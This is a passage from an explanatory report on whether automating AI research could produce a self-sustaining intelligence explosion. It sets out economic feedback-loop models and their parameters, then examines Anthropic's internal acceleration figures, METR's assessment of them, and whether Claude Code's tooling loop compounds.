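- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the r of earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli proves that the two conditions are also sufficient within the model. If AI took over every task, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in the simplest loop.

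In this model, AI gains capability only when it learns a task that only people could do before. Doing a familiar task better raises its efficiency instead, because one excellent piece of work counts as several adequate ones. Tadepalli objected to this equivalence for research as a whole but finds it more plausible within a single task.

### Whether recent progress meets both conditions

For efficiency returns, Tadepalli uses the estimate of r given earlier, 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), which is just above the threshold. No one has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability returns from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

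The calculation has four steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.
2. To find out how much work a longer horizon automates, Tadepalli looks at how long METR's test tasks take people. The pattern among the longest tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.
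3. Together, these figures imply that software progress shrinks the human-only share by about 1.16 log points a year, or by more than two-thirds.
4. With σ at 0.61, the human ceiling rises by 2.97 log points a year. Research input grows by 0.86, so capability returns are 2.97/0.86, or 3.45.

The 95 per cent interval for capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22. Much of the uncertainty comes from the second step, which relies on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None of them took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by a similar amount if σ is 0, meaning that extra work on one task can't make up for neglecting another. With both changes, capability returns fall to about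 0.5, which is too low to meet the condition.

METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. If AI takes over well-defined tasks quickly but stalls on choosing research directions, time horizons will overstate how fast the share of work that only humans can do is shrinking.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
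|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent in the first row is the share of draws that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the range for each input to cover the published evidence, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ranges and get a different share. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The 49 per cent therefore mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows. Most of the data also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and the equations may not hold once AI does most of it.

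The share also applies only inside the model, which leaves out experiment compute. A company could meet both conditions and still have too few chips to test its AI researchers' ideas. The model also doesn't fully account for AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli counts this only as higher efficiency on existing tasks, although it might change research much more than that.

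The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust than the 49 per cent figure, because it depends only on which returns are lower. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. At the model's central estimate, a government could prevent an explosion by lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent or capability returns by about 70 per cent. But the margin of error for efficiency returns is many times larger than 6 per cent, so the government couldn't tell whether it had lowered them enough.

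### Measuring the strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues make fewer assumptions about how people and AI divide the work. They multiply the strengths of three links, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

The first link in the model runs from research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Its strength is r, the return to research effort, which is set at 1 because research input and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second link runs from efficiency to AI capabilities, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The third link runs from capabilities back to research effort.

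With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to a gain of 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' accounts of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

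On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam used the same model to argue that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong, so people using the same model can disagree widely about its inputs. The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models from publications, the threshold would be about 8 per cent per point, and the loop would already sustain itself. If r were 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold would be more than 18 per cent.

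In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the link from capabilities back to the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. Engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up are weak evidence about this link, because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate this link, using the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AIs as researchers. They multiply that share by a factor for how far better AI can substitute for a larger amount of AI, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget this way if the factor is 0.3, and even the whole budget would fall just short if it is 0.15. AI companies don't publish the share they spend.

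Tadepalli disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues about what is most uncertain, partly because they build their models differently. Tadepalli derives AI's contribution to research from assumptions about tasks, which leaves efficiency growth as the main unknown. Cunningham and colleagues avoid those assumptions, so they have to measure AI's contribution directly. Their approach can show that the feedback loop is too weak, but not whether more AI labour or a wider range of abilities would strengthen it more.

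In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an intelligence explosion that only made AI better at finding algorithms would have little effect on the rest of the economy. Whether it spread would depend on how much each further gain in efficiency improved AI's broader abilities. Those abilities might depend on data that AI companies can't produce with better algorithms.

A loop too weak to sustain itself through software alone could still accelerate with outside funding. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, where AI raises output and some of that output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite in the model. Because this growth draws on progress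 and spending throughout the economy, it would not be a software-only explosion.

### How quickly the loop can repeat

The models so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to find the next. In Tadepalli's model, AI technology becomes infinite within a finite time if both conditions are met. That can't happen if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, as Ord expects. Ord calls the length of a trip the generation time.

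Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles efficiency and that the first takes 12 months. Each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months. Development time reaches that minimum after seven generations, or just under four years. From then on efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate, doubling every three months, or rising 16-fold a year, compared with twofold in the first year.

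Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would first be exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, then continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off as software approached its limits. Only the second phase counts as acceleration, but the third could bring more progress. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year, which could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated again.

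Generation times depend on the kind of improvement. A new method of making chips can take decades, better training takes months, and an agent can change its harness in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off if its model stays the same. The shrinking gains of AIDE² fit that expectation.

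Ord doesn't put numbers on the model. The most important feedback in it is how quickly, and how far, AI can shorten the generation time, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. In this analysis, measured returns above 1 over a few years are some evidence that an explosion is coming, but they can't confirm one without strong assumptions about the equations, and returns below 1 can't rule one out. Returns may change later, or the generation time may stop falling.

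### Erdil's forecast

In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped estimate r for computer chess. He meant a loop that improves efficiency by many factors of ten before it stalls, using a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Such a loop might, for example, bring ten years of progress in six months. He was doubtful mainly because he thought the evidence was not strong enough to justify high confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040.

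Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put the chance above 50 per cent in the same discussion. He thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards and quickly remove weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

Researchers also disagree about how long the loop would last. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that an explosion was unlikely to continue for more than one factor of ten of algorithmic progress, which equals about one year of AI progress at recent rates, however quickly it happened. Davidson and Houlden's own range starts at six factors of ten. Neither side has direct evidence of the limit.

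Even so, Erdil's forecast is less sceptical than it first appears. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, ten years of progress fit into one year about 20 per cent of the time and into four months about 10 per cent of the time. Erdil's six-month burst falls between the two. But the simulation's figures apply only after AI has taken over all AI research, whereas Erdil's includes the chance that this doesn't happen within three years. The comparison is also rough, because Erdil gave six months only as an illustration.

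Erdil has also come to expect faster progress. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that automating every task people can do remotely would take about another 30 years.

### Explosion, burst or slowdown

In all these models, small changes in the assumptions can lead to very different futures. The table shows what would happen if AI companies stopped adding chips and people.

| Assumptions | Result |
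|---|---|
| AI does all the research, r (after allowing for fixed compute) stays above 1, and the limits of software are far away | An explosion |
| AI does a growing share, efficiency and capability returns both stay above 1, and experiment compute doesn't run short | An explosion |
| The conditions for an explosion hold, but each generation takes some minimum time | Acceleration, then fast exponential growth until software nears its limits |
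| r starts above 1, but software is near its limits or AI can improve only part of it | A temporary burst that accelerates and then slows |
| r is below 1, but AI suddenly supplies far more research labour | A temporary burst that starts fast and slows from then on |
| AI labour grows quickly, but AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly | A slowdown, with people as the bottleneck |
| AI takes over tasks quickly, but AI labour per unit of compute grows too slowly | A slowdown, with too little AI labour |
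| Labour can't replace experiments, and experiments must grow with the largest training runs | A slowdown, even with unlimited AI labour |

A slowdown here means the growth rate falls, though efficiency could still improve a great deal. AI companies are also still adding chips and people, so progress could stay fast or speed up even if the loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration.

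## What acceleration inside AI companies shows

AI companies are still adding chips and people, so none of them has tested what AI could do for research with both held fixed. Their records can still show how fast progress is and how much of that speed comes from AI. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published some internal figures and let METR examine many more.

### Anthropic's own figures

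Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before a preview of Claude Code was released in February 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high.

Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The overstatement could be large, since among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, agents also raised the number of lines about eightfold but releases by only 20 per cent.

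Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies a large gain. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. To illustrate this kind of calculation, suppose code has a weight of one-third in research output, and everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results, has a weight of two-thirds. In a Cobb-Douglas function, if code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But if agents' code is twice as wordy as people's, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

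Anthropic's staff give higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that if AI gave a fourfold labour uplift, the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

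Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR's own earlier trials showed that developers can badly misjudge their speed.

Anthropic also tests its models directly by giving each new one the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, the goal is fixed and a program can check the result, so the test covers the kind of research that agents do best.

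In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which bears on the dispute over whether small experiments can replace large ones.

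Mythos Preview chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time in a test of 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Because the test used only such moments, the figure is useful for comparing models but doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the researchers.

### METR's assessment

None of these figures measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving overall. METR tried to measure that in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to do the work. They also report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

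METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. As Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

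METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rate 1.9 times the earlier one means that a year now brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
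|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could be slower.

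Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos Preview came out, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Few people had predicted a doubling. Greenblatt had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

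METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but considers this very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

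METR also found no obvious bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But the company it studied can keep buying chips, so this finding is poor evidence about what would happen if its chip supply were fixed.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement let METR disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings. The redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The public evidence therefore supports the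 estimate of speed better than the estimate of AI's share.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a three-step argument to work out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

First, a model's abilities depend on training compute as well as software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from software. Suppose software used to supply half of each year's progress. For total progress to double from 1 to 2, software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so software has to improve three times as fast. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty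 about the speed-up and its causes.

Second, researchers need experiment compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research input grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress two to three times then takes four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Because Anthropic has already had several months of accelerated progress, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

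The third step could matter much more than this suggests. Suppose software used to double in efficiency every year and now doubles twice a year. After one year, it is one doubling ahead of its old path. If r is 1, the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find as they would have been on that path, so research input must be twice as high to keep the new pace. With equal weights, this means four times the labour, so an initial uplift of 4 would have to reach 16. If r is 2, it would have to reach only 8. Cotra's figure of ten is reasonable if returns are fairly high or if AI has been driving the acceleration for much less than a year.

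Cotra compares an uplift of ten to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra finds the match with the calculation surprisingly good, but such reports can do little to confirm it.

The calculation also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, extra labour can at most double the pace, so a threefold speed-up would require more chips.

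### How much comes from extra research compute

Anthropic has been adding chips, which changes the estimate of how much AI contributes to its acceleration. Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026) that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more compute.

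Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress varies as:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the compute used for research stays the same, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If that compute doubles, twice the labour is enough, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.

The next table applies this formula to METR's range of estimates. It assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress and that 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, including any extra compute the company bought because of AI. It leaves out Cotra's third step.

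| Overall speed | Speed with only AI's part of the rise | Speed of software progress | Labour uplift needed if research compute stays on its old path | Labour uplift needed if research compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

Under METR's main estimate, extra compute reduces the required labour uplift from about 5x to 2.4x. The 2.4x figure is close to Kwa's conclusion that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but below the staff's own estimates.

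When labour and compute rise by the same factor, the exponents give their shares of the speed-up, 55 per cent for labour and 45 per cent for compute. Dividing the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44 per cent for AI labour and 36 per cent for research compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli supports the argument with METR's interviews. One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

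METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not rule out faster growth in research compute. Denain and Wu explain that before a model's final training run, companies use compute to run experiments of various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A company could therefore increase its research compute sharply while its largest training runs grew no faster than before.

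Tadepalli's estimate assumes that each extra unit of research compute costs the same as the last. In practice, a company short of chips has to take them from training or paying customers, and each additional chip it takes costs more than the last. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and more of the credit should go to AI labour. Barlark reports that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share of the credit to reach 80 per cent. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to research, but finds it implausible that a leading AI company would be that slow.

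Published spending figures fit Tadepalli's argument but can't confirm it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show whether research compute began to grow faster around the time that progress did, which we would need to know to test the argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of how companies allocate their compute, which would eventually help.

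The disagreement is partly about whether to count extra research compute as part of AI's effect. If Anthropic bought that compute only because AI had made it more useful, METR could fairly credit AI with the whole effect when explaining why the company sped up. But that total is misleading as evidence for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which there are no extra chips to buy. If research compute had stayed on its old path, a labour uplift of 2.4 would have made software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast.

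If Anthropic stopped adding chips altogether, it would also lose the progress that comes from growing training compute. Assuming that growth accounted for half of earlier progress, the pace would immediately drop from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate. The pace would then rise or fall depending on how strong the feedback loop was with the existing chips.

The company can buy more chips partly because better AI models bring in more revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This feedback loop between revenue and computing power may be strong, but it depends on customers, investors and chip factories as well as on research.

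AI's share of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, because its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the policy, progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right, the case that AI is the cause is weaker.

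The first condition is also borderline. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The margin of error is too large to tell whether the true figure was above or below two.

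### A higher speed or a rising speed

A company's progress can speed up once and then continue at the new rate, but self-sustaining acceleration requires the rate to keep rising. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in efficiency. A one-time speedup would make the line steeper but still straight, while self-sustaining acceleration would make it curve upwards.

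Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress since 2023. It compared several curves, including a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, by testing how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. The best fit across the three accelerating measures was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

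In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that dates from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of one OpenAI had already gone through. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's scores didn't make a similar shift until late 2025. Both companies' trends look roughly straight before and after the break. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that OpenAI, whose researchers also have agents, didn't speed up again.

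This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. METR still believes AI is the main reason progress remains fast, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. The rival explanation is therefore a plausible account of how Anthropic's acceleration began, but outsiders can't tell how much of the pace in 2026 it explains.

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising. A pace that climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.3 would have the same average as a constant 1.9. Halfway through the year, the difference between the two would be only about five weeks of progress at the rate before the speedup. That would be very hard to detect with noisy scores and a limited number of models.

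A loop below the threshold would also produce a steady higher speed while outside inputs kept growing. Suppose that every 1 per cent of software progress leads, through AI's help with research, to a further k per cent, where k is the strength of the loop, or r × s. That further progress leads to another k² per cent, and so on. If k is below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the total is 1/(1 − k) per cent, so growth in chips and staff produces 1/(1 − k) times as much progress as it would without feedback.

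If feedback made software progress 2.44 times as fast, as in the table's row for METR's main estimate, k would be about 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, which implies the same k. Such a close match is probably luck, because both figures are very uncertain. The formula also assumes that the loop has had time to settle and that chips and staff have kept growing at their old rates. Removing the effect of extra research compute, as Tadepalli does, reduces the speedup to 1.6 times and k to about 0.39.

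If k is 0.4 to 0.6, AI would speed up research a lot, but progress would slow if chips and staff stopped growing. The loop could still get close to the threshold, because k should rise as AI takes over more of the research, unless falling returns to research effort cancel this out. The pace rises steeply as k approaches 1. Feedback multiplies it by 2.5 at k = 0.6, by 5 at 0.8 and by 10 at 0.9. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year depends on AI's contribution growing this quickly.

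Another year of scores would help test that warning. If the pace stays at 1.9, the next year will bring 1.9 years' worth of earlier progress. If it has been climbing from 1.5 to 2.3 and keeps climbing at the same rate, the next year will bring 2.7 years' worth. Both values are within the margin of error of METR's current estimate, so researchers will need more precise measurements as well as more time.

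## Is developer tooling a small-scale model of automated AI research?

Outsiders may need years of scores to learn whether an AI company's research loop accelerates, and companies keep much of the evidence secret. A developer can run a tooling loop in a week on an ordinary budget. If the two loops worked the same way, anyone could study automated AI research on a small scale.

Some developers see AI-assisted tooling and automated AI research as versions of the same thing. spacebrr's post *you don't need a frontier lab for rsi* (2026) distinguishes "weight-layer" self-improvement, in which a model helps to train its successor, from "context-layer" self-improvement, in which everything around the model changes but the model doesn't. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Both are feedback loops, but almost all of their parts are different.

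| | Developer's tooling loop | AI company's research loop |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Instructions, skills, tests and scripts, usually for one codebase | Models, training methods and data, as well as tooling |
| Who improves it | A developer or small team, with agents | Thousands of staff, with agents |
| How they check results | Tests that run in seconds or minutes, plus a person's judgement | Benchmarks and training experiments that can take weeks, plus researchers' judgement |
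| What stays fixed | The model, until its maker releases a new one | Nothing at present; in a software-only explosion, the stock of chips |
| How fast gains feed back | By the next session | At once for tooling, after about three months for a newly trained leading model |
| Where the ceiling lies | The most that the current model can do with ideal tooling | The most that software can get out of the chips, unless experiments or judgement run short first |

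The most important difference is probably that improving developer tooling leaves the model unchanged. Suppose ideal tooling would make a developer three times as fast with today's model. Better tooling can bring the developer closer to that limit but can't raise it. If an AI company then releases a model that doubles what people can do with the same tooling, the limit rises to six times, and the next such model raises it to twelve.

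Some systems change both the model and its tooling. In *SIA* (Hebbar and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews recent attempts at a task and decides whether to edit the harness or retrain the model. This could show how much a fixed model limits a feedback loop, but Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, considers the evidence provisional. The model doing the tasks was much weaker than the one directing the changes, so some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

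### Ding's argument about Claude Code

Claude Code is a rare case of agent tooling that builds itself. Its head, Boris Cherny, described it in June 2026 as "100% written by Claude Code" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Cherny thinks it may be "the first product that actually just takes off".

Ethan Ding, in *claude code is not making your product better*, argues that if a better Claude Code helps its team improve it faster, the product should already be improving at a rising rate and its lead over rivals should be widening every quarter. By Ding's account, Anthropic had the tool to itself for seven months, yet Codex launched months later and was soon competitive. Ding concludes that the limits on product quality are good ideas and the taste to leave things out, not the writing of code. In Ding's comparison of two project-management programs,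 Jira has taken 56 times as much engineering effort as Linear but scores six points lower on quality.

A team that works 1.5 times as fast for seven months gets only 3.5 months ahead, and the lead stops growing once a rival has an equally good tool. Ding, by contrast, suggests that even a 1.5-fold gain in speed should put the first team rapidly further ahead of everyone else. The table compares this one-time gain with a loop in which speed grows by half every seven months, with leads measured in months of work at the original pace.

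| Leader's speed | What the rival does after seven months | Lead at 7 months | At 14 months | At 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1.5 times | Gets an equally good tool | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grows by half every seven months | Copies the leader's tooling and keeps up with it | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Grows by half every seven months | Starts its own loop from the beginning | 1.6 | 5.9 | 22 |

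The gap between a lab and its rivals widens only if gains compound and rivals can't copy the tooling. Even then, the gap is small at first. It is also doubtful that Anthropic kept its tooling to itself, because it released a preview of Claude Code to the public in February 2025, although its staff could use unreleased models.

### Whether Claude Code is pulling away

Adoption figures support either side. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers by a company that sells programming tools, found that the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18 per cent in January to 39 per cent in May–July, while Codex rose from 3 to 16 per cent. Claude Code's lead therefore grew from 15 to 23 percentage points, but the ratio of its users to Codex's fell from 6 to 2.4.

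More recent figures conflict too. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an August article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported tracking data showing that Codex grew by 20.8 per cent in four weeks and Claude Code by 5.2 per cent. But Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83 per cent of agents' identifiable output on public GitHub to Claude Code as of 1 December, up from 77 per cent in the August edition. This count understates Codex's share because it measures Codex in pull requests, each of which can contain many commits.

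None of these figures measures how good the products are. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) points out that companies build their review process, tests and internal tooling around one coding assistant and then rarely switch. A product can therefore extend its lead in customers without being better than its rivals. The products also run on different models. Mesh Intelligence's *The Loop Is the Easy Part* notes that Claude Code's visible improvement in late 2025 could have come from a better model, a better harness or both.

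The most convincing reply to Ding is that copying could hide compounding from anyone who compares rivals, though it wouldn't stop the leader's own product from improving faster and faster. Weng finds that the main coding agents have settled on similar loops and tools. TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026) recounts that Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, after which rivals could study it directly. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reports that Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days, and that Microsoft launched its own version two to three months later.

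Anthropic and OpenAI may also be the wrong companies to compare, since both use their own agents to build those agents. In June the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) applied a test similar to Ding's and reached the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be releasing products and models faster while other AI companies were not. Spending estimates fit this view. Rojas cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimating that Claude Code and Codex took $24 billion of the $34 billion that companies spent on AI coding this year. Independent makers of coding tools grew 2.9-fold while the market grew 7.7-fold, so their share fell from about four-fifths to 30 per cent. Owning the best models could explain this shift without any compounding in tooling. Google also makes both models and a coding agent, Antigravity, yet JetBrains found that Antigravity's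 share of developers stayed at 6 per cent.

Some of the gains may go into doing more things instead of improving one product faster. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Customers might notice fewer failures, but they wouldn't see a new feature. Meanwhile, Orosz found that the text box on Claude's website was deleting the first words that paying customers typed. Anthropic fixed the bug three days after the complaint spread online.

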